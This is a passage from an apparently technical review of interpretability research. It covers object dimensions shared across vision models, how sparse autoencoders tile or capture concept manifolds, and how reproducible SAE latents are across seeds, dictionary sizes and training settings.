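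### Object dimensions in 162 vision models

NMF does not have to depend on the axes. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks whose layers differ in size and have no common axes. They showed each network the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations **z** just before the output layer. They converted the distance between every two images into a similarity,

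*Sᵢⱼ* = exp(−‖**z***ᵢ* − **z***ⱼ*‖² / 2σ²),

and looked for a non-negative matrix *W* with 50 columns such that *S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ. Each column is a "dimension" and gives every image a loading. Distances don't change when the activations rotate, so neither does the result. The similarities are also positive from the start, which avoids the shift that Benson and colleagues had to apply to satellite-image vectors before they could use NMF.

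Mahner and colleagues measured how widely each dimension recurs by matching the dimensions of every two networks as closely as possible, then averaging each dimension's match across all the other networks. They adjusted this score so that 0 means a chance-level match and 1 means a perfect match in every other network. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the method on the same network agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below the level the method can reach.

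The shared dimensions mostly corresponded to kinds of objects. Volunteers looked at the 64 images with the highest loadings on each dimension and judged what they had in common. They named a shared concept for 80% of the most shared dimensions, whether or not the images also looked alike, and found nothing in common for 78% of the least shared. Among the most shared tenth of dimensions, differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variance in loadings. Among the least shared tenth, differences between pictures of the same kind of object accounted for about 71%.

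NMF favours categories, so its results don't by themselves show that vision networks converge on them. Each column of *W* adds similarity between all the images that load on it, so a column works best when those images all resemble one another. The two ends of a scale from small objects to large ones are unlike each other, so a single non-negative column can't represent it as a scale. PCA could do so with negative codes at one end and positive codes at the other, while NMF would need several overlapping groups to cover the scale. Showing volunteers only the images with the highest loadings also hides any gradual decline in loading across the rest.

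The contrast between shared and unshared dimensions is harder to attribute to NMF, since both come from the same procedure. If NMF alone produced the categories, they should be about as common among the unshared dimensions as among the shared ones. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks also scored near zero. The ranking of models stayed largely the same when Mahner and colleagues switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes.

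The shared dimensions also matched biological vision better. Networks with higher average scores were better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys (*r* = 0.74) and at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (*r* = 0.76). For the odd-one-out task, Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half had a small but consistent advantage, with 42% accuracy compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

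However, removing a less shared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a more shared one. Mahner and colleagues note that NMF cannot recover features in superposition, so some of the dimensions that meant nothing to the volunteers may be mixtures of features that another method would separate.

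## Continuous concepts seen through sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use SAEs to separate features in superposition, but each latent has only one direction. A concept such as temperature may instead lie on a *manifold*, a smooth, low-dimensional shape like a line or a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, published in April 2026, examines how SAEs handle such concepts, first in artificial data and then in a language model.

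### Capture, shattering and dilution

The researchers extended the linear representation hypothesis by replacing directions with manifolds. In their version, an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold active on the input. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the usual sum of directions. They used the extended hypothesis as a working model and did not claim that it holds for networks.

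A manifold's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its *embedding dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it, and an embedding dimension of 2, because it lies in a plane.

An SAE *captures* a manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise the SAE *tiles* the manifold, through either shattering or dilution. In *shattering*, each latent is active on its own stretch of the manifold and rarely at the same time as the others, much as each place cell in an animal's brain fires when the animal is in a particular place. In *dilution*, several latents are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of latents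 is far larger than the embedding dimension. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately in all three regimes, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one applies.

The study's main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions, and *k* of the dictionary's atoms span exactly that subspace. If the dictionary is also incoherent enough, so that the largest absolute cosine μ between any two atoms satisfies

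μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

and the reconstruction error on the manifold is small, then those *k* atoms alone rebuild the manifold with an error of the same order. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, and for a sphere below 1/5.

The theorem has limited relevance to trained SAEs. It assumes that the right *k* atoms exist, but training isn't guaranteed to produce them. A dictionary that tiles a circle finely also breaks the condition on μ. Finally, the proof replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the unexplained remainder. Unlike an SAE, this search can give atoms negative coefficients. An SAE therefore needs at least three latents to represent a circle around the origin.

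In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which an SAE has to split a manifold. If the number of latents that can be active at once is no larger than the local dimension of the data, and the error is low, then some neighbouring activations must use different sets of latents. In the simplest case, an SAE with one active latent cuts a circle into tiles. The local dimension counts everything that varies in an activation, and they found that it increases over the course of a text. A fixed number of active latents may therefore be enough for the opening words but too small later.

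### Forty-eight known shapes

To test the three regimes, the April 2026 researchers built artificial data from eight kinds of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, 48 manifolds in total, then centred each manifold, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

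To score capture, they selected the atoms that best accounted for one manifold's true contribution, starting with as many atoms as its embedding dimension and then trying a few more or fewer. They set all the other latents to zero and measured how much of the contribution remained. The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. With many more, dilution occurred.

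This peak doesn't quite match the idea that a fixed group of latents jointly represents each manifold. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so a sum of four of them needs 10 or 11 coordinates. With only four active latents, each manifold gets about one at a time, so the latents for a circle have to activate on different inputs. Another measure, based on which latents are active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, which better matches the 10 or 11 coordinates needed.

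The benchmark is also probably easier than a language model. The study defines superposition as a total embedding dimension greater than the number of dimensions available. The benchmark's manifolds have a total embedding dimension of 126 in a 128-dimensional space, so they just fit without superposition, though they still interfere a little because their random subspaces are not perpendicular.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

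The language-model tests used activations from layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the last token of each prompt. The nine concepts included temperature (150 values), age (99), year (199) and combinations of weekday and time (420). PCA plots showed lines for temperature and age, a circle for weekdays, a helix for years and a curved bowl for colours. PCA can by itself produce curves from smooth data, so the plots are weak evidence for the exact shapes. But they do show that similar values have similar activations, which is enough to justify studying how an SAE divides up those activations.

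The researchers trained 25 SAEs of five kinds (standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens. Each had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For the main analysis, they kept the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

None of the five kinds of SAE appeared to capture the manifolds compactly. As the researchers added latents one at a time, the explained variance for a manifold kept rising until the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They concluded that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. Some of the excess is unavoidable because latents combine only in non-negative amounts, so surrounding a point in *k* dimensions takes at least *k* + 1 of them, or 2*k* if they come in opposite pairs. The published curve also averages over manifolds and SAEs, so a few concepts that an SAE did capture might not be visible in it.

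Many of the ten most important latents for years tiled the timeline, each responding smoothly over a limited range that overlapped with others. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 does not fit the tiling pattern well, because it does not cover a single stretch of the timeline. It could simply be detecting the token "7". Llama 3 models split numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so "1997" becomes "199" and "7", and the saved activation is the one at "7".

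For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components, ran each SAE on them and coloured each point by its most active latent. The latents divided the space by day. TopK SAEs cut it into sectors by angle, while L1 SAEs cut it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts. The borders between days therefore depend partly on the encoder, especially where there are few real activations.

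It is less clear that the SAEs broke up a continuum here. Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time hardly moves this model's weekday activations, which form seven groups once the effect of the preceding words is removed. If the activations for the 420 prompts also form seven groups, one latent per day describes them accurately. Temperature and age are better tests of tiling because their values are much closer together.

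The geometry was easier to recover from the atoms than from the codes. When the researchers projected activations onto the space spanned by the top three atoms for weekdays or colours, the plot resembled the original PCA plot more closely than plots made from the codes did. Although different SAEs had poorly matching atoms, they gave points on the same manifold closely matching coordinates.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

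If an SAE spreads a concept over many latents, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Grouping latents whose atoms point in similar directions can fail, because two atoms that capture a circle may be at right angles, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions. Chains of close neighbours could still connect the atoms, but only if the tiling is fine enough.

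The researchers therefore looked at when latents are active. They reduced each code to on/off values, with *sᵢ* = +1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists originally used for magnets:

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*).

The number *hᵢ* accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall. The *coupling* *Jᵢⱼ* measures how latents *i* and *j* depend on each other, given the states of all the other latents. If latent *j* switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that latent *i* is active are multiplied by exp(4*Jᵢⱼ*). A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about sevenfold, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor. A coupling of zero means the two latents have no direct link. For example, latents for "rain" and "wind" may often be active together, but if a latent for weather reports fully explains this, their coupling is zero.

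The sign of the couplings indicates the regime:

| Regime | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | Mostly positive, because the latents are active together |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative, because each latent's stretch excludes the others |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed: positive within a stretch, negative between stretches |

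Latents that belong together can have positive or negative couplings, so the researchers searched for groups with strong couplings of either sign. They then checked whether the codes in each group varied along only a few dimensions.

Negative couplings don't prove that a concept is continuous, because latents for separate categories, such as French, German and Spanish text, would also exclude one another. In a tiled continuum, neighbouring latents should overlap and distant ones should not, so that one can put the latents in order. The study defines its regimes by the average sign of the couplings, which does not capture this order.

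The researchers compared ways of grouping latents on a set of nine, using labelled data to choose three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three sets clearly, while the angle between atoms and the correlation between activation strengths did not. But a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising model. This small test therefore supports grouping latents by which ones are active together more than it supports the Ising model in particular.

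The Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a BatchTopK SAE without using labels. It also found an unexpected group that seemed to track measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers present this unsupervised search as a way to generate hypotheses. They describe the whole approach as a workaround, because mixed couplings in the dilution regime make groups hard to identify.

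### Steering between averages

The study's steering experiments did not use SAEs. The researchers sorted the activations for a concept into 5 to 10 bins, such as temperature ranges, and averaged the activations in each bin within the leading principal components. They then moved one prompt's activation in small straight steps from each average to the next. For temperature, the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

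This is good evidence that the model's output can vary gradually with temperature. As with Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday curve, it does not show that natural activations occur all along the path, and the result may depend on the layer.

The researchers also suggest that tiling explains why steering with a single latent often works badly, since adding more of one atom pushes the activation off the curve. This is plausible, but the steering experiments don't test it.

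### Discrete states in a 3D network

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, concluded that a network can represent even a continuous quantity in discrete states. They studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors and rebuilds the object from them. Each vector has 64 numbers and is linked to a point sampled from the object. The team trained a BatchTopK SAE on vectors from 53,000 objects. The SAE had 512 latents, with an average of eight active at once.

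Most latents formed stripes, each active only for points within one or more bands along an axis. Because a point's position varies continuously, one might have expected a few latents that grow stronger along each axis. Miao and colleagues took the stripes as a sign that the network stores position in discrete states.

The stripes are weak evidence for this, because an SAE can produce them from continuous data too, as Michaud and colleagues' SAEs did on a circle. Dora-VAE also receives each point's coordinates as a positional encoding, which typically consists of sine and cosine waves. A latent that follows the positive half of such a wave and is zero elsewhere would be active in evenly spaced stripes, even though the wave is smooth.

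The stripes also depended on the training run. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs on different parts of the data and measured how similar their atoms were after alignment. The average similarity was 0.42 with 256 latents, but only about 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect it fell because a larger dictionary can tile position in more ways. If the network had fixed positional states, different SAEs should agree more closely on where those states are.

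The stronger evidence comes from how the network responds when latents are removed. Miao and colleagues chose 16 latents for each object and removed each one in 20 equal steps, rebuilding the object after every step, for a total of 848,000 ablations. The error usually rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the rise was more abrupt for latents whose removal did more damage. Removing one positional latent made parts of an object disappear and others appear elsewhere, without sliding between the two places.

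The error could rise slowly at first even without a threshold. If the output moved away from the original object at a constant rate, the squared error would grow roughly as *t*², where *t* is the fraction of the latent removed. It would reach half its final value at *t* = 0.71 and rise fastest at the end. For the most damaging ablations, the error instead reached half its final value near *t* = 0.5 and then levelled off, which suggests an abrupt change in the decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds the object. Individual vectors may change even more abruptly, because each curve combines the effect on many vectors that could have different thresholds.

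Even so, the response could be abrupt without position being stored in discrete states. The decoder predicts *occupancy*, whether each location in space is inside the object, and this output is close to on/off however the network represents position. The SAE also determined the direction of every ablation. Removing a positional latent moves a vector away from one position without moving it to another, so the vectors in between may not correspond to any position.

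A better test would move a vector gradually between two nearby positions, using averages of real vectors as the temperature experiment did. Miao and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced one positional latent with another, which raised a cobblestone path without changing its shape. But they replaced the full amount at once, so the result doesn't show whether a gradual change would have moved the path smoothly or made it jump.

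Miao and colleagues did check one possible SAE artefact. When removing a latent did little damage, the error tended to reach its halfway point unusually early or late, depending on the latent. The amount of damage explained about 18–19% of the variation in the halfway point beyond what the latent's average strength and how often it was active explained. Those two properties each explained less than 6%. They concluded that the SAE had not caused the shift. However, this check concerns where the change happens, so it can't show whether the underlying states are discrete.

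### Methods that keep a shape together

One way to avoid tiling is to let a single latent cover several directions. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, did this by replacing the weighted sum in an ordinary latent with a weighted sum of squares:

*z* = λ₁(**v**₁·**x**)² + λ₂(**v**₂·**x**)² + …,

where the **v**s are perpendicular directions. With two directions and equal weights of 1, the latent's value on the unit circle is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle. One latent can therefore cover the whole circle. Its value shows that the concept is present, and the activation's coordinates along **v**₁ and **v**₂ show where on the circle it lies.

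A bilinear autoencoder assumes that the table of pairwise products of an activation's coordinates, rather than the activation itself, is a sum of a few patterns. These products stay the same if every coordinate changes sign, so a latent has the same value at opposite ends of a scale centred on zero. A researcher would have to look at the coordinates to tell the two ends apart.

Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latents on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5: latents with one direction, latents that combine a small selection of directions, and unrestricted latents. The error was highest for latents with one direction and lowest for unrestricted latents, as expected, because each kind includes the previous one as a special case. Five dimensions captured most latents well when they were restricted to a small selection of directions, but most unrestricted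 latents used nearly all the dimensions available.

The plots of individual latents are more informative, because the method does not force them to look continuous. One latent places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, while another, for references to the United States, contains separate clusters. Dooms and colleagues selected these examples by hand and leave it to future work to test whether the model uses the shapes. The method also leaves individual latents unstable. Latents agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

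Another approach is to approximate a curved shape with flat patches. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a *mixture of factor analysers*, which divides activation space into regions and models an activation in region *k* as

**x** = **μ***ₖ* + *Wₖ***z** + noise.

Here **μ***ₖ* is the centre of the region, and the ten columns of *Wₖ* are directions in which activations vary around that centre. Shafran and colleagues trained models with about 1,000 to 32,000 regions on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

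This method assumes that activations form clouds that vary in only a few directions. It starts from k-means groups, so it can split a continuum at arbitrary places, although the local directions preserve variation within each region. Broad concepts also remain spread over several regions. Emotion, for example, was spread over neighbouring regions, with separate ones for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions that a language model judged, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

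Shafran and colleagues rated 96% of their decomposition as interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, against 29% for SAEs. These figures are hard to compare because the methods of judging differed. People judged the position within a region by whether an activation's nearest neighbours had something in common, while a language model judged each SAE latent by whether an existing description of it fitted the text.

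Their results on specific facts are more useful. In a test of which parts of a decomposition encode a place's continent, the method scored 82–86% and SAEs scored 71–72%. In Gemma, the region centres alone were enough to keep this score. In another test, on the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%. Continents therefore seem to differ mainly between regions, while answer position seems to vary within them.

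The method also has drawbacks. In the April 2026 paper, a mixture of factor analysers trained for comparison explained only about 55% of the variance. The paper also proves a limit on methods that represent concepts by points. When an activation is the sum of two concepts, a point near the data represents a combination of the two. If any of ten temperatures can occur with any of ten colours, representing every combination takes 100 regions, while representing each value separately takes only 20 latents. The local directions in Shafran and colleagues' method may reduce this problem by letting one concept vary within a region.

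Two further methods aim to preserve continuity along a text. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, so different latents may represent the same topic from one word to the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that meaning changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserved 20% of the latents for slow information and added a loss term that rewards similar codes for adjacent tokens and different codes for tokens from other texts. On Gemma-2-2b, classifiers identified the subject of an exam question much better from these codes than from BatchTopK or Matryoshka codes, and identified parts of speech about as well.

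Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They assume that only the new part is independent from token to token, and require only that part to be sparse. The predictable part followed the events in a story and changed smoothly over a dialogue. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance, which supports separating out a predictable part. However, 500 unrelated vectors would also account for some of that variance.

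Both methods build in smoothness over time, so a smooth code is not evidence that the network's own representation changes smoothly. Continuity over time also differs from continuity along a concept. A latent could stay active throughout a weather report and still respond the same way to 40 and 90 degrees.

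## Recurrence across runs and settings, and comparison with random baselines

A simple check on an SAE is to train it again with a different *seed*, the number that determines its random starting weights. This gives a second dictionary for the same activations. If a latent reflects something in the network, a similar one should appear in both dictionaries. But latents that tile a circle need not recur, because nothing in the data fixes where one tile ends and the next begins. Researchers have also replaced parts of the SAE, or the whole network under study, with random numbers to see which results still hold.

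### Changing the seed or the size of the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of SAE. A blog post from EleutherAI, where both work, reports an overlap of about 53% for a pair of TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, and a smaller overlap for larger SAEs. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, so an interpretable latent will not necessarily appear in another run.

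To decide whether two latents match, researchers usually compute the cosine between their atoms, which is 1 when the atoms point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They either pair the two dictionaries one to one or match each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. A common threshold for a match is 0.7. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. But the threshold is loose, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46° apart, and about half of one atom's squared length lies outside the direction of the other.

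*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed that latents also vary with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued that latents are therefore not "canonical", meaning that they are not the one correct set of parts. The EleutherAI post makes a related point about meta-SAEs, which break the latents of another SAE into smaller pieces. A continuous concept would produce this dependence on dictionary size, as the circle did with 4, 8 and 24 atoms, but so would a broad category with real subcategories, because a larger dictionary has room to list them separately.

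### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents recur across SAEs, which a single overlap figure can't show. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at once. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The fraction of dictionaries with such a match is the latent's *reappearance rate*.

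The mean rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near the mean. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues call stable, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which they call unstable. Pairing the atoms one to one instead of by nearest neighbour gave almost the same matches. Recurrence was much higher than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, though the model and dictionary here were also much smaller.

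Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling and punctuation, such as words that begin with "Tor". Stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

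Stable latents also contribute more to reconstruction and next-token prediction. When Gerasimov and colleagues set some of them to zero, the explained variance dropped and GPT-2 predicted the next token less well. Removing four times as many unstable latents had a much smaller effect. The factor of four was meant to compensate for how rarely unstable latents are active (0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). It more than compensates, so the comparison is conservative.

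This is reassuring for someone who wants a summary of what a layer mostly contains, but less so for someone who monitors a rare property, because a latent that matters on one input in a million hardly affects an average. The weak effect may also explain the instability. Training minimises squared error, so it only weakly constrains the direction of a latent that barely changes that error.

### A subspace that recurs while its latents change

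Individual unstable atoms rarely reappear across runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they occupy much the same region in every run. The directions that best summarised the unstable atoms of one SAE also summarised those of the other SAEs well. A classifier trained to identify unstable atoms in one dictionary worked about equally well on another.

A continuous or multidimensional concept would produce this pattern. Every SAE that reconstructs an evenly filled circle needs atoms that span its plane, so the same plane recurs across runs. As with the k-means arcs, the atoms fit equally well after any rotation within the plane, so their directions depend on the random start. The April 2026 manifold study gives this as a reason to expect different dictionaries from different seeds.

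The inference does not work in reverse, because a subspace can recur while its latents change even when the underlying features are purely categorical. The best evidence is an artificial example from Gerasimov and colleagues, who planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Crowding into a small subspace was therefore enough to make the latents unstable, even though each of the 20 crowded features was either present or absent, with no degrees.

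The match rate of 0.25 in the example suggests that many of the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane or mixed in other features, rather than only differing in direction within a shared plane across seeds. If two runs each learned twenty atoms at random angles in the same plane, an atom from one run would match at least one from the other more than 99% of the time at a threshold of 0.7.

In GPT-2, the shared region is also far too large to be a single concept. Gerasimov and colleagues measured *effective rank*, an estimate of how many directions a set of atoms spreads over. It was roughly 450 to 500 for unstable atoms (59–65% of the 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable atoms. The region may contain many small manifolds, crowded categories, or both.

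A loose threshold can also make arbitrary divisions of a simple continuum look stable. If an SAE puts four evenly spaced atoms on a circle, every point on the circle is within 45° of an atom, and the cosine of 45° is 0.707. Every atom in one such SAE would therefore have a match in another at a threshold of 0.7, however the atoms were rotated. With 24 atoms, even the worst match would have a cosine of 0.99. The latents for a circle like the weekday ring could therefore count as stable even if every seed divided it in different places, so a high reappearance rate does not show that the boundaries between latents come from the network.

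### How the settings change the result

The kind of SAE has a large effect on recurrence. On the same layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable in an SAE with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents. But it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. A JumpReLU SAE with 58 active latents came between the two, with 3.4% unstable latents and 88% of the variance explained. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improved the reconstruction but made the latents less stable.

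Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes*. The results may differ because the studies had different numbers of dead latents. These latents never activate, and a comparison can either include or exclude them.

Reproducibility is easy to increase without improving the results. PCA has no random start, so it gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, even when the data are a random walk and the components are sine waves. An L1 penalty may stabilise the latents because it picks out one of many equally good solutions, but that solution isn't guaranteed to be the one the network uses.

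Results also vary between layers and models, so no single figure describes how reproducible SAEs are. In a comparison that covered several models, the unstable share in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. It was at most 4.2% in the three layers of Gemma 2 2B that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. A larger dictionary can raise or lower the unstable share. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of the small model Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. In the main GPT-2 setting, longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

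The sparsity penalty can change what two models appear to have in common. A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on two models at once, with one atom per model for each latent. When the models are a base model and its chat-tuned version, a latent whose base-model atom is near zero looks like something that chat tuning added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that changing the sparsity penalty changed which latents seemed exclusive to the chat model.

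The shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in an ordinary SAE explains how this can happen. If the penalty increases with the length of a latent's contribution to each model, a feature that is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model can lose its base-model part completely. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though both models have the feature and differ only in its strength.

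### Agreement from a shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed *archetypal SAEs* to reduce seed dependence. An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, but an archetypal SAE makes each atom a weighted average of representative data points, usually k-means centres, or keeps it within a limited distance of such an average. In matrix form, the weighted averages are *D* = *WC*, where the rows of *C* are the centres and each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. They reported that dictionaries from different runs agreed more closely with one another under this constraint.

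Brzozowski and Chung argue that the agreement between runs came from their shared starting point. The published method computes the centres once and uses them for every run, and *W* starts as the identity matrix, so each atom begins at one of the centres. Two runs therefore have identical dictionaries before training, and their similarity afterwards could simply mean that training did not move them far apart. Showing that the data lead different runs to the same answer would require runs that start with different dictionaries and converge.

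They tested this on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with random starts for both kinds of SAE. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens, ordinary TopK SAEs had converged to about 0.17. Archetypal SAEs began at about 0.88 and reached only 0.35, even though both runs still used the same centres.

They also separated the constraint from the starting point, in Pythia and in the image model DINOv2, using one-to-one matching:

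| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | *R*², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | *R*², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

*R*² measures reconstruction, and a lower distance means better agreement across runs. An ordinary SAE that started from the k-means centres agreed better across runs than the archetypal SAE and also reconstructed the activations better. The archetypal constraint was therefore not necessary for this agreement, and it seems to have reduced agreement in these tests.

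Cosines can also be misleading when activations lie far from the origin. All the k-means centres then point in roughly the same direction from the origin, so their cosines are high even when they represent different things. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2, but both averages were close to zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. They report that the archetypal paper describes such a step but that the public code omits it.

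The objection to the original stability claim is convincing, because two runs with the same starting dictionary can't test convergence. The evidence that the constraint makes matters worse is limited to one layer of one small language model and images of rabbits, and the experiments used the original code's settings without searching for better ones. A shared start can help different teams work with similar latents, but it also makes an arbitrary choice permanent. K-means runs on the emotion vectors agreed only partly with one another, and always starting an SAE from one of those runs would hide the disagreement.

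*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, traces part of the instability to the design of the SAE. Each latent has an encoder direction as well as an atom, and ordinary training does not force them to align. In standard SAEs, their inner product clusters near 1 for some latents and near 0 for others, and those with values near 1 are more likely to turn up in another dictionary (*r* = 0.65). Forcing the inner product to equal 1 for every latent improved both reconstruction and agreement between seeds in Gemma 2 2B. If a change to the encoder reduces seed dependence, some of that dependence came from freedom in the SAE and is not evidence about whether the concepts are continuous.

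Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests these directions help with reconstruction.

### Different atoms with similar effects

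Even when runs find different atoms, those atoms might do the same things. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make this claim for physics-informed networks in *PHYSSAE*. Such a network predicts a physical quantity, such as temperature, at a given position and time, and its training penalises predictions that violate a known differential equation. Patil and colleagues trained three networks on each of six problems, then three SAEs on the last hidden layer of each network.

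The dictionaries had few closely matching atoms. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine between atoms was 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The SAEs had 512 atoms in 128 dimensions. Two dictionaries of random directions that size would average roughly 0.25, so the observed average is only modestly above chance.

Patil and colleagues measured an atom's effect by subtracting its contribution from the hidden layer and recording where the predictions changed. They then calculated the smallest fraction of positions and times that contained 80% of the change. This fraction averaged 0.32 for the SAE latents that best matched physical concepts and 0.59 for principal components. They conclude that the localisation is a property of the network's representation, not of any particular SAE.

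The evidence for this is weak. The atoms disagreed across SAEs trained on the same network, but localisation was compared only across networks with different seeds. The stated spread is below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the spreads printed with the results range from 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because these include differences between concepts.

The localisation may also follow from sparsity. The last layer's output is a linear function of its activations, so removing latent *k* changes the prediction at position *x* and time *t* by

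*zₖ*(*x*, *t*) × a constant.

The predictions change only where the latent is active. An average latent was active on 15–28% of the grid, whereas a principal component is nonzero almost everywhere. Any sufficiently sparse code would therefore look more localised than PCA, regardless of its atoms or what the network had learned.

A comparison with other latents of similar average strength could have ruled this out, but its outcome is unclear. By the paper's definition, a negative difference means the concept-matched latent is more localised, which was true for only two of the six problems. The discussion, however, treats positive differences as successes.

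### SAEs with random parts

Recurrence tests compare one trained SAE with another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares trained SAEs first against known features and then against SAEs that could learn only part of what they normally learn.

As the known features, they used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they made each data point from about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were common and most were rare, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200.

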